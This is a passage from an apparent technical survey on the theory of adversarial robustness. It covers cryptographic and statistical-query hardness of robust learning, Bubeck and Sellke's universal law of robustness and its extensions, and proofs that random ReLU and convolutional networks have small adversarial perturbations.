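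The hidden direction is hard to detect from averages. Along it, both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, just like the noise. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for class 0 and 3 for class 1. Along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, these two averages are typically about 2.9999998 and 3. In the full construction, the classes have the same averages for many more powers, and the number of matching powers grows with D. The construction also uses many hidden directions at once, which moves the classes farther apart.

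The proof relies on there being exponentially many sets of directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, where the structure could be hidden. Each query can detect only a tiny fraction of these sets. For all the others, the answer for pure noise is correct to within τ, so the query gives the learner almost no information. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if τ is exponentially small.

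At this point even ordinary classification is hard. Bubeck and colleagues then added a coordinate that equals 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A linear classifier that reads this coordinate makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary with a radius above ρ can erase it, which leaves only the hidden directions to distinguish the classes. With unlimited computing time, a learner could find a robust classifier from roughly D examples. This classifier withstands perturbations up to a radius that grows like (log D)^0.49, which is small relative to the typical input length of √D.

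An algorithm outside the statistical-query model might still solve the task, though Bubeck and colleagues considered this unlikely. In 2018, the only known problems that were exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involved linear equations over finite fields, such as finding a parity rule from noise-free bits.

### A robust label inside a code

Cryptography makes it possible to rule out every efficient algorithm, but only under an assumption. The construction has a durable part, which determines the label in a way that is hard to learn, and a fragile part, which contains the label itself. A ten-bit example shows how it works. The messages are three-bit strings, and a hidden rule labels a message 1 if its first and third bits differ.

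1. Write each bit of the message three times. The message 110 becomes 111 111 000.
2. Append the label. The first and third bits of 110 differ, so the label is 1 and the full input is 111 111 000 1.
3. Let the adversary flip one bit. If it flips the last one, a classifier that reads only the last bit gives the wrong answer, although it makes no mistakes without an adversary.
4. A robust classifier ignores the last bit, takes the majority in each block of three, recovers 110 and applies the hidden rule. If the adversary flips a bit inside a block instead, the other two copies outvote it.

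A learner could easily find this hidden rule, since there are only eight messages. The cryptographic version replaces it with a pseudorandom function, a rule that is fast to compute with a secret key but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. With a 128-bit key, about 9,300 examples are enough to identify, with 99% confidence, a key whose rule is wrong on at most 1% of messages. But trying the keys one by one could take 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Once the adversary has removed the label bit, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing on new messages.

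Gourdeau and colleagues showed that any hidden rule works, as long as it is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. Suppose a fast algorithm could learn robustly on the longer, ten-bit inputs. One could then learn the hidden rule itself by taking labelled messages, repeating their bits, appending their labels and running the robust learner on the results. To classify a new message, one would repeat its bits, append a random bit and apply the learned classifier. Because that classifier has to be right whichever bit comes last, it gives the message's true label. A fast robust learner would therefore solve a learning problem that is assumed to have no fast solution. The argument works under both the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions.

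Because of this reduction, decades of hardness results also apply to robust learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys many of them. Some hold even if the learner can choose inputs and get their labels. Under one average-case assumption, even rules that depend on only about log D of the D input bits are hard to learn.

Most of these results assume more than ordinary worst-case hardness, because a learner only has to do well on average over the examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds for ordinary learning from NP-hardness alone, when the learner must also use few examples. The reduction turns each labelled message into exactly one robust training example, so it preserves limits on both the number of examples and the running time.

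Repeating bits protects the message only weakly. With a 128-bit message and three copies of each bit, the construction tolerates one flip in 385 bits. Degwekar and colleagues used stronger error-correcting codes, which tolerate flips in one eighth of the encoded bits. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues had asked how large a perturbation a task's best classifier must withstand before an efficient learner can achieve even modest robustness. If one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can fail even when the best classifier withstands perturbations proportional to the size of the input.

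### Robust classifiers that are too slow to run

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* that a robust classifier can exist but be too slow to use. Their example uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Class 0 consists of random D-bit strings, and class 1 consists of the generator's outputs from D/2-bit seeds.

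For D = 1,000, the generator has at most 2^500 outputs among the 2^1000 possible strings. Fewer than one in two billion random strings lies within 100 bit flips of an output. A classifier that answers "class 1" whenever some output lies within 50 flips of its input is therefore almost always right, even after an adversary flips 50 bits. But this classifier has to search through the outputs. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, any efficient classifier does barely better than guessing, even without an adversary. Adding a bit to each input that reveals its label makes classification without an adversary easy.

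They then tried to build a task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn. They used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that lets its owner recognize the generator's outputs quickly. The key was the pair of prime factors of a large number, and they assumed that without the factors it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo that number.

Degwekar and colleagues found a flaw in this construction. The key works only if a certain part of the string is intact, and the adversary can corrupt that part. The owner could try to undo the corruption by testing every possible set of flips, but this is practical only against a very weak adversary. In a string of 1,000 bits, there are 166 million ways to flip 3 bits and 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip 10. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2019 conference paper and pointed to the repair Degwekar and colleagues had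 proposed, which is to protect the string with an error-correcting code.

Degwekar and colleagues also showed that some tasks have no fast robust classifier even if cryptography is impossible. Their construction encodes a message together with the value of a very hard function, like the one in Nakkiran's second construction. A counting argument proves that such functions exist, because there are far more functions than short programs. However, nobody can generate examples for this task efficiently, since doing so requires computing the function. If one-way permutations exist, a variant of the task allows efficient generation.

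### Noisy parity

Another construction by Degwekar and colleagues uses strings of 8s bits, for some number s, and does not start from a code designed to protect a message. Every string in class 0 satisfies the same list of parity checks, each of which requires the bits in a given set of positions to add up to an even number. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. If a check covers an odd number of positions, the flip makes its sum odd, so that check alone separates the classes perfectly. A learner can find such a check from examples by solving linear equations.

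A little noise makes most checks useless. Let s = 1,000, so that the strings have 8,000 bits, and let the adversary flip 9 of them at random. A typical check covers about half of the positions, so the number of flips inside it is about equally likely to be even or odd. But the creator of the task has built in 1,000 secret checks that cover only 9 positions each. Except in rare cases, no position appears in more than 9 of these checks, so even 31 carefully chosen flips spoil at most 279 of them, and a majority vote of all 1,000 still gives the right answer.

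Under the noisy-parity assumption, no efficient learner can classify the attacked strings better than by guessing. (At s = 1,000, a computer could find the short checks by trial and error. The assumption concerns what happens as s grows.)

In this task, a learner can generate unlimited new examples of both classes and still be unable to classify them robustly. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, generated images improved robustness.

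In a related version of the task, the adversary can flip a tenth of the bits. Degwekar and colleagues assumed that noise at this level is hard to remove even after unlimited time studying the code in advance. If that is true, no fast robust classifier exists. In their formal theorem, the adversary can flip a quarter of the bits, but that is enough to make many pairs of examples from opposite classes identical, so even a slow classifier could not be robust.

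| Durable part of the input | Assumption | Fast robust classifier | Bits the adversary may flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded value of a very hard function | None | Does not exist | One eighth |
| Encoded value of a pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist | Exists, but is hard to learn | One eighth |
| Parity checks, low noise | Noisy parity is hard | Exists, but is hard to learn | About √s of 8s |
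| Parity checks, high noise | Noisy parity is hard even after unlimited preparation | Does not exist | One tenth |

Degwekar and colleagues built similar tasks from learning with errors, a version of noisy parity that uses large whole numbers instead of bits. These tasks limit the adversary's changes in the ℓ∞ norm. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the evidence for the hardness of learning with errors as strong, because a fast solution would also give fast quantum algorithms for the hardest cases of certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in high dimension).

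### If robust learning fails, cryptography follows

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose that some classifier correctly classifies at least 90% of each class under every allowed perturbation, but that one fast attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy. Then one-way functions exist, and therefore so does secret-key encryption.

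In the proof, the attacker perturbs examples from both classes. The robust classifier can still tell the two sets of perturbed examples apart, so their distributions must be very different. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, because such an algorithm would be a classifier that withstands the attack. By a known theorem, two distributions with these properties can be used to construct a one-way function.

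If the learner can generate new examples, the task resembles public-key encryption. To encrypt a secret bit, the sender generates an example of the corresponding class and lets the attacker perturb it. The receiver recovers the bit by using the robust classifier as the decryption key.

They called this a win-win result, since either robust learning is feasible or its failure provides new cryptography. They would be very surprised if ordinary tasks such as classifying images turned out to yield encryption schemes. They therefore suggested that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably find it, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm yet.

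The argument also works with other percentages. If the robust classifier has accuracy a and no efficient learner exceeds accuracy b, it is enough that (2a − 1)² is greater than 2b − 1. For a = 95%, b can be as high as 90%, so the theorem could apply to a task on which learners do fairly well but not as well as possible.

The assumption about the attacker is harder to meet. A single attacker has to defeat every efficiently learned classifier without adapting to any of them, whereas attacks on image networks usually follow the gradients of the network they target. Degwekar and colleagues did not know whether hardness against adaptive attackers also leads to cryptography. The theorem also does not rule out hard natural tasks. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the optimistic conclusion depends on how unlikely they are to be found in photographs.

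### Attackers with limited computing power

Computationally hard problems can also protect a classifier, because an attacker's computing time is limited too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to build an example. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce, but anyone can check with a public verification key.

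The construction starts with any classifier that is accurate but vulnerable to small changes in its input. For each input, the creator of the data generates a new pair of keys, signs the input, and attaches the signature and the verification key, which is protected by an error-correcting code. The new classifier first checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it gives the same label as the original classifier, and otherwise it abstains. Abstaining on a changed input does not count as a success for the attacker.

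An attacker who changes the signed part of the input needs a new signature, which no fast algorithm can forge. They could replace the verification key with their own, but the error-correcting code means this would take too many changes. An attacker with unlimited time can forge the signature by trying every possibility, and because signatures are short, this adds few changes to the input. If the original classifier had a standard error of 5% and a robust error of 90%, the new one has a robust error of about 5% against fast attackers and at least 90% against attackers with unlimited time who may make slightly more changes.

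Garg and colleagues showed that the classifier does not need the option of refusing to answer. On another task, where it must always choose a label, its robust error is almost zero against fast attackers but about 50% against attackers with unlimited computing power. They also added digital signatures to tasks that are hard to learn robustly. Every efficient learner then fails against an unlimited attacker, although some classifier withstands every fast attacker.

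Conversely, if the data can be generated efficiently and fast attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones, then it is possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no fast algorithm can find. Protection that relies on attackers having limited computing power therefore requires problems in NP that are hard on average.

Photographs do not come with signatures, and checking one would also reject harmless changes such as compression. Limits on computing time hardly hinder attacks on current image networks, since a few gradient steps are often enough. Still, Garg and colleagues noted that methods for certifying robustness count every perturbation, even those no attacker could find in practice, and suggested certificates that cover only fast attackers.

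### When the metric is unknown during training

The results so far assume that the learner knows which perturbations are allowed. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens if the learner gets this information only after training. The paper notes that people may overlook a small shift or rotation of a picture as easily as a small change to its pixels, and that no single norm covers all of these.

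In a small version of the task, an input contains three encrypted copies of its label, each with its own very long key, and the adversary may replace one specific copy. The learner knows all three keys. A classifier that stores all three can decrypt the copies and take the majority. A classifier with room for only one key can still be robust if the learner knows in advance which copy the adversary may replace, because it can store the key to a different copy. If the learner does not know this, the adversary can test which copy affects the classifier's answers, choose a metric that lets it change that copy, and replace it with an encryption of the wrong label.

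If there are 100 copies and the metric protects just over half of them, a learner that knows the metric needs only one key. If the adversary chooses the metric later, any efficient classifier that can store fewer than about 50 keys fails. The proof needs an encryption scheme in which knowing most of a key does not help with decryption, and Döttling and colleagues built one from standard assumptions such as the hardness of learning with errors. A large enough classifier can be robust under every metric in the family, so the obstacle is the combination of limited memory and an unknown metric.

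### Half-spaces

An adversary does not always make learning computationally hard. If some half-space classifies every training example robustly, a learner can find one quickly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x + b. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift this sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the classifier is robust on the example (x, y) if

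y(w·x + b) > ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|).

The conditions for all training examples form a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Under the ℓ2 norm, the learner can choose the flat boundary with the widest margin. The hard tasks described above therefore need robust classifiers that are not half-spaces, even though a half-space based on the label coordinate makes no errors without an adversary.

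Wrong labels can make half-spaces hard to learn. If no half-space fits all the examples, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, even for ε = 0. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes for another class of rules, such a result does not rule out improper learners. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* gives a lower bound without this limitation, based on learning with errors. It covers half-space learners that must also check their assumptions about the label noise, when that noise can be as high as one half. The difficulty comes from the labels rather than from perturbed inputs, but robust learners can face it too, because ordinary learning is robust learning with ε = 0.

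Intersections of half-spaces are also hard to learn. Suppose an input is positive when it lies in all of D^c half-spaces, for some constant c above zero. With c = 1/4 and D = 10,000, that is only 10 half-spaces. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules in general, whatever form its output takes. For rules on bit strings, the reduction of Gourdeau and colleagues then gives a task that is easy to learn without an adversary but hard to learn robustly.

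*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows that, under the error-region definition, the exponential sample sizes described earlier for random bit strings also apply to linear classifiers.

### What photographs would have to contain

These constructions would explain why image classifiers are vulnerable only if photographs contained both an easy signal that small perturbations erase and a durable signal that no efficient learner can extract. There is good evidence for the easy signal, since networks trained without an adversary are accurate on ordinary images but fail under attack.

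There is much weaker evidence for a robust signal that exists but is computationally out of reach. Human vision is fast and apparently robust, which suggests that visual tasks are unlike the constructions in which every robust classifier is slow. It is weaker evidence that robust classifiers can be learned efficiently, because people may inherit part of their visual system through evolution, much as the creator of a noisy-parity task starts with the secret parity checks.

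In the cryptographic tasks, every efficient learner does little better than guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, Wang and colleagues' network reached a robust accuracy of 70.7% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Efficient learners can therefore extract much of the signal that survives perturbations of this size.

A partial version of the problem is harder to rule out. If 30% of the images carried their durable signal only in encrypted form, efficient learners could reach at most about 73% robust accuracy, by learning the other 70% and guessing on the rest. We cannot tell from the accuracy of today's networks alone whether they face such a limit or just lack data or computing power. Steady gains from larger networks and more generated images would be evidence against a limit of this kind, while a plateau far below human performance would be weak evidence for one.

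A hardness theorem also concerns a family of tasks, usually one for each possible key, and describes how computing time grows with the size of the input. CIFAR-10 is a single task of fixed size, so if a fast robust classifier for it exists, some fast algorithm outputs that classifier without using the training data. To apply the theorem to photographs, one would have to specify a family of image distributions that a learner might face and show that some of them hide their labels in this way.

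Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is. The existing constructions all start with a secret and build the data around it. They prove that limited computing power can be enough to make every learned classifier vulnerable, but they don't show how often this happens in data that wasn't built this way.

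## The model size that smooth fitting requires

Even with enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner fails if its model is too small to represent a robust classifier. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on the size a model needs to fit noisy labels smoothly, meaning with a function that changes slowly as its input changes. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters, because each label gives one equation to satisfy, but fitting them smoothly takes about nD, where D is the dimension of the inputs.

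The theorem concerns regression, with labels between −1 and 1 and mean squared error. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label for a given input, and no function can have a lower expected error on new data. Suppose that the training error is at most σ² − t for some t above zero, so the model has fitted part of the noise. If the model has p parameters and the inputs have a typical length of about 1, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least about

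(t/σ) · √(nD/p),

up to constants and logarithms. For n = 50,000 and D = 3,072, the square root is 55 when p = n and falls to 1 when p = nD, or 154 million. The bound covers every setting of the parameters at once, so no training method can avoid it.

### Why smooth functions cannot match noise

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. This means that if a function f has Lipschitz constant L, its value at a random input differs from its mean by u or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−Du²/(2cL²)). The constant c is 1 for Gaussian inputs with typical length 1.

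Suppose that the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and that f fits them all.

1. The mean of f is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so f takes that value with probability at most 2 · exp(−D/(2cL²)). For D = 3,072, L = 10 and c = 1, this is less than one in two million.
2. About half of the labels require that value. The inputs are independent, so a given f fits all n labels with probability roughly exp(−nD/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
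3. If the model can represent only N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nD/L²). A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about nD/L².
4. A real model represents infinitely many functions. But if its weights are bounded and small changes to them change the output only slightly, a finite grid of weight settings approximates every function. The logarithm of the grid's size is about p, up to a logarithmic factor, so p must be at least about nD/L².

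For partial fits, Bubeck and Sellke showed that f can have a training error below the noise level only if its values correlate with the noise. The values of a nearly constant function cannot, because the noise averages out to almost zero.

They also gave a construction that matches the bound. It stores every training input and label, which takes n(D + 1) numbers, and puts a smooth bump of the right height around each input. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart, so each bump can fall to zero before it reaches another training input. Projecting the inputs onto a quarter of the dimensions removes about three quarters of the parameters but doubles the Lipschitz constant. The original construction is large, smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but it is useless on new inputs because they also lie more than 1 from the training inputs, where it outputs zero.

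### The numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the sizes of robustly trained networks, in a discussion they called highly speculative. They replaced D with a smaller effective dimension because images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Values per image | 784 | about 200,000 |
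| Effective dimension assumed | 15 to 150 | roughly 700 to 7,000 |
| Parameters the law predicts | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| Parameters of robustly trained networks | 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The prediction overlaps this range and fits the results better than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small by a couple of orders of magnitude.

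That suggestion depends heavily on the effective dimension. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require only 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may not suit the law, because data on a small surface behave as if their dimension were higher. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on new images under the ℓ∞ norm, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm.

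None of these comparisons includes the constants in the theorem. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit but unoptimized constants. With 50,000 examples and D = 3,072, that version implies a Lipschitz constant above 1 only if the model has fewer than about 150 parameters. The law describes how the required size grows with n and D but does not give a usable threshold for a particular dataset.

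### If the labels are clean or the model stops early

Without label noise, the labels might be a simple smooth function of the input, such as its first coordinate. A linear model with D + 1 parameters fits this function exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many examples there are.

About 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong, according to an estimate cited in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022). Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treated the ordinary test error of a good model as the noise level, which is a couple of percent for MNIST. They suspected that versions of the law hold without noise, but proving them would require analyzing how learning algorithms behave.

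A learner can also avoid the law by stopping once its training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke pointed to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

### If the inputs do not satisfy isoperimetry

Isoperimetry holds for the Gaussian, sphere and cube distributions of the earlier theorems. It also holds on some curved surfaces, where the surface's own dimension replaces D. The theorem allows mixtures of such distributions if there are far fewer clusters than training examples.

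Without isoperimetry, a model can fit nearly all its data with a smaller Lipschitz constant than the isoperimetric formula √(nD/p) gives. Suppose each input has a single 1 among D = 100,000 coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and n = 1,000 of these inputs are drawn at random and labeled by coin toss. A model can store one weight wᵢ between −1 and 1 for each coordinate and output the sum of wᵢ · max(2xᵢ − 1, 0). It fits every label except in the few cases where the same input appears twice with different labels. At most three coordinates of a point in the unit ball can exceed one half, so the model's Lipschitz constant there is at most 3.5. With p = 100,000 weights, the formula would give about 32.

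Wu and colleagues proved that a weaker bound, about t√(n/p), holds for every distribution in a ball of radius 1. They concluded that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, citing networks with 10⁶ parameters that can robustly fit CIFAR-10. Those networks would also satisfy the original law if CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 20, so we cannot tell from them which bound is closer to the truth. The weaker bound is also a weak requirement because, according to Peter, Wu and colleagues showed that fitting below the noise level takes roughly nt² parameters even without smoothness, and with that many parameters t√(n/p) is only about 1.

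Their other bound applies to models of any size and requires a Lipschitz constant of at least a constant times t · n^(1/D). The bound grows with n because more inputs in a fixed space must lie closer together while their noisy labels still differ, so Wu and colleagues suggested that removing training data could help when the dataset is very large for its dimension. For 50,000 examples and D = 3,072, however, n^(1/D) is only 1.004, and doubling it would take 2^3072 times as much data. Fitting the data only down to the noise level avoids the bound without discarding any examples.

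Some distributions have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows but still concentrate. Peter proved that the full √(nD/p) law holds for them if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger models, Bubeck and Sellke had described a weaker bound of about n√D/p, which would allow a smooth fit with n√D parameters. For D = 3,072, that is about 55 parameters per example, instead of the 3,072 that the full law requires.

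Peter also relaxed three other assumptions:

- **Uneven mixtures:** If some clusters concentrate less than others, the bound depends on the average of their constants c instead of the worst one.
- **Several outputs:** With K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant weakens by at most √K, or 3.2 for ten classes. It does not weaken if the noise is independent of the input.
- **Dependent examples:** The law holds when each input depends on the previous one through a Markov chain, but only for models with far fewer parameters than examples.

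### If the weights can be arbitrarily large

A single real number of unlimited size can encode an entire function, so parameter counts mean little without a limit on the weights. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2^D). With high probability, some value of this parameter fits at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^D/100 inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is only about D^1.5, while the law would require it to be exponentially large. The construction uses a very complicated activation function, and they did not find a similar example with ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

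Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that two-layer networks obey the law whatever the size of their weights. For m neurons, the conjectured bound is √(n/m), which matches √(nD/p) because each neuron has about D parameters. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it for ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks, up to one logarithmic factor. (Wu and colleagues presented their own bound as progress on this conjecture, but it counts parameters instead of neurons and is weaker by a factor of √D.)

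Shmalo's proof uses the folds in the network's output. Each ReLU neuron creates a fold along a flat surface, where the slope changes abruptly. Folds on different surfaces cannot cancel, and if the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the slope can change by at most 2L at any fold. Any such network therefore has an equivalent form with bounded weights, however large its original weights were. The argument fails for smooth activation functions, which have no folds.

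The law also applies to large networks that have been compressed. If only s weights are nonzero, s replaces p in Bubeck and Sellke's bound, and the size of the original network affects the bound only logarithmically.

### Smoothness and robustness can come apart

Many classifiers choose a label from the sign of a score f(x). If an input's score is m away from zero and f has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label. A small L alone does not guarantee robustness, because dividing f by 1,000 also divides L by 1,000 without changing any label.

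A robust classifier can also have a large L. Suppose two classes lie 1 apart and the score rises from −1 to 1 within a strip of width 0.001 midway between them. L is 2,000, yet no perturbation shorter than 0.4995 changes any label. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, including places where there are no data. Bubeck and Sellke noted that a function can fit all the labels even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. It can do this with narrow spikes at the training inputs, and an adversary starting from a new input may be unable to reach those spikes.

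When training labels are wrong, a smoother fit can spread the error to nearby points. If f has Lipschitz constant L = 2 and gives a score of −1 to a training input whose true label is +1, it gives a negative score to every point less than 0.5 away.

A model as large as smooth fitting requires may still not be robust. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues, who found that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, were not robust at any size.

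### A law for classifiers

To avoid the problem of rescaled scores, von Berg, Fono and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with the mean distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary (*The Price of Robustness*, 2026). They considered a finite class of classifiers and let p be the natural logarithm of its size. A network with 32-bit weights belongs to such a class, with p about 22 times the number of weights.

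Suppose that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, p is at least n, and even the best classifier in the class has some error on new data. Under mild conditions on the classifiers, any classifier whose training error is clearly below the best one's error on new data has a mean distance from the boundary of at most √(p/(nD)), up to constants. Ignoring those constants, this bound is 0.018 for p = n and D = 3,072. At most 18% of inputs can then be farther than 0.1 from the boundary, so an adversary with ε = 0.1 can change at least 82% of the answers.

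With p = nD, the theorem no longer rules out a decision boundary far from most inputs. If the inputs form a single Gaussian cluster, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still rules this out, unless the classifier gives almost all inputs the same label. With balanced classes, such a boundary requires separate clusters, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to that case.

They also proved a version for infinite classes, which limits the mean absolute score divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the mean distance to the boundary, so a small ratio does not prove that the boundary is close.

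Von Berg and colleagues trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy and used attacks to estimate the mean distance. This distance grew with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, while standard measures of weight size did not. It also grew with width in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. These results agree with the direction of the law but do not test its threshold. The largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network had about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nD, and these networks reached only around 50% test accuracy.

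### What fitting noise does to robust error

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust error on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derived a link from the fact that a perturbation of size ε changes f by at most Lε. If the ordinary training error is at most σ² − t, the robust training error is at most

(√(σ² − t) + Lε)².

The robust error on new data is at least σ². For example, with σ² = 1, a training error of 0.25 and Lε = 0.2, the robust error is at most 0.49 on the training set but at least 1 on new data. A smooth function that fits noise can therefore look much more robust on the training set than it is on new data. The guaranteed gap comes from the noise, not the adversary, and is largest at ε = 0.

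More and colleagues used this gap to recover the n^(1/D) bound. They also obtained a bound that depends on ε for functions with limited robust error. The dependence on ε does not make the law stricter, because setting ε = 0 gives a stronger requirement for the same functions. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, and More and colleagues reported no experiments.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, directly studied how low the robust error of any method can be if it must fit every training label exactly. The robust error compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the true value at the original input. They assume that the inputs fill a D-dimensional cube fairly evenly, the noise is Gaussian, and the true function is smooth.

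Without an adversary, fitting noisy labels exactly need not slow learning, because a function can match the true function almost everywhere and reach the labels through very narrow spikes. An adversary can move a new input onto one of these spikes, which adds an error of order nε^D, roughly the number of training inputs within the adversary's reach. Once that number is about 1 or more, the robust error no longer tends to zero as n grows, and eventually it increases like log(nε^D). This added error disappears if the method is allowed to miss each label by a large enough constant times √(log n).

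More data can therefore make an exactly fitted function less robust. Peng and Yang demonstrated this with one-dimensional inputs between −2 and 2, noise of variance 0.5 and ε = 0.1. When the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, the robust error of an exact-fitting method rose from 1.23 to 2.25, while the robust error of an ordinary smoothing method fell from 0.19 to 0.12. On average, the adversary can reach 4 training inputs in the smaller set and 15 in the larger one. The largest squared noise averages 1.23 among 4 labels and 2.22 among 15, so noisy labels near each test input can explain almost all of the exact-fitting method's error.

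They also trained a network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower, using 300 examples. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the median standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The median robust error at ε = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04, although the results varied widely between random splits of the data. With seven predictors, the relative increase in robust error was smaller.

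Peng and Yang concluded that networks that fit their training data exactly cannot be optimally robust. This conclusion depends on the data's dimension, D. For n = 50,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, nε^D is 0.5 when D = 5, but less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ when D = 3,072. The theorem would therefore matter for photographs only if their effective dimension were very low.

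## Why ordinary training can miss a robust network

Training can produce a fragile network even when the network is large enough to be robust, because many settings of its weights fit the training data and only some of them resist an adversary. The theorems on this problem describe networks with particular weights, so they don't rule out a robust network with other weights. Some cover the random weights at which training starts, and others cover the weights that training approaches. All of them use ℓ2 perturbations and count an attack as successful if it changes the network's prediction.

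### Networks with random weights

The simplest case is a linear function f(x) = w·x whose D weights are independent normal random variables with variance 1/D, so the vector w has length about 1. For an input of length √D, f(x) is a normal random variable with standard deviation 1, and moving the input a distance t directly opposite to w lowers f(x) by about t. For D = 3,072, a step of length 2 can flip the sign of f(x) for about 95% of random weight vectors, though it is less than 4% of the input's length of about 55. Such a small step is enough because only a small part of the input lies along w, while the adversary can put the whole perturbation there.

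A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its neurons switches on or off, so the same argument works if the gradient of the output stays large along the adversary's path. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for random networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For an input of length √D and weights scaled to keep signals the same size from layer to layer, the proof has four steps:

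1. The output is rarely larger than √(ln D).
2. The gradient has at least some constant length. Layers that narrow this strongly cannot shrink it further, even if a large share of their neurons are off.
3. A step of length about √(ln D) switches off too few neurons to change this.
4. The output therefore falls at a constant rate along the gradient, and a path of length about √(ln D) takes it past zero.

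An adversary can find the perturbation by following the gradient. The result holds for most inputs from any distribution, including data that some other classifier labels robustly.

In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer networks that need not narrow. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended it to any fixed depth, showing that a single gradient step flips the output. The step's length is proportional to the input's length divided by √D, with a constant that can grow exponentially with depth. The theorem requires every layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer. This allows almost any shape of network in the limit, but the power in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers. For a network with one hidden layer and equal widths, the width must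 be a number with at least about 780 digits, even if the remaining constant is 1, so the theorem does not cover networks of realistic size. Montanari and Wu later removed the width condition.

The limit on depth is necessary. A wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. For example, perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 after two. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth is at least D³ and the widths lie in a suitable range, then with probability at least 90% the output is nearly the same for all inputs of a given length. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same label.

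### Random convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved this for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width.

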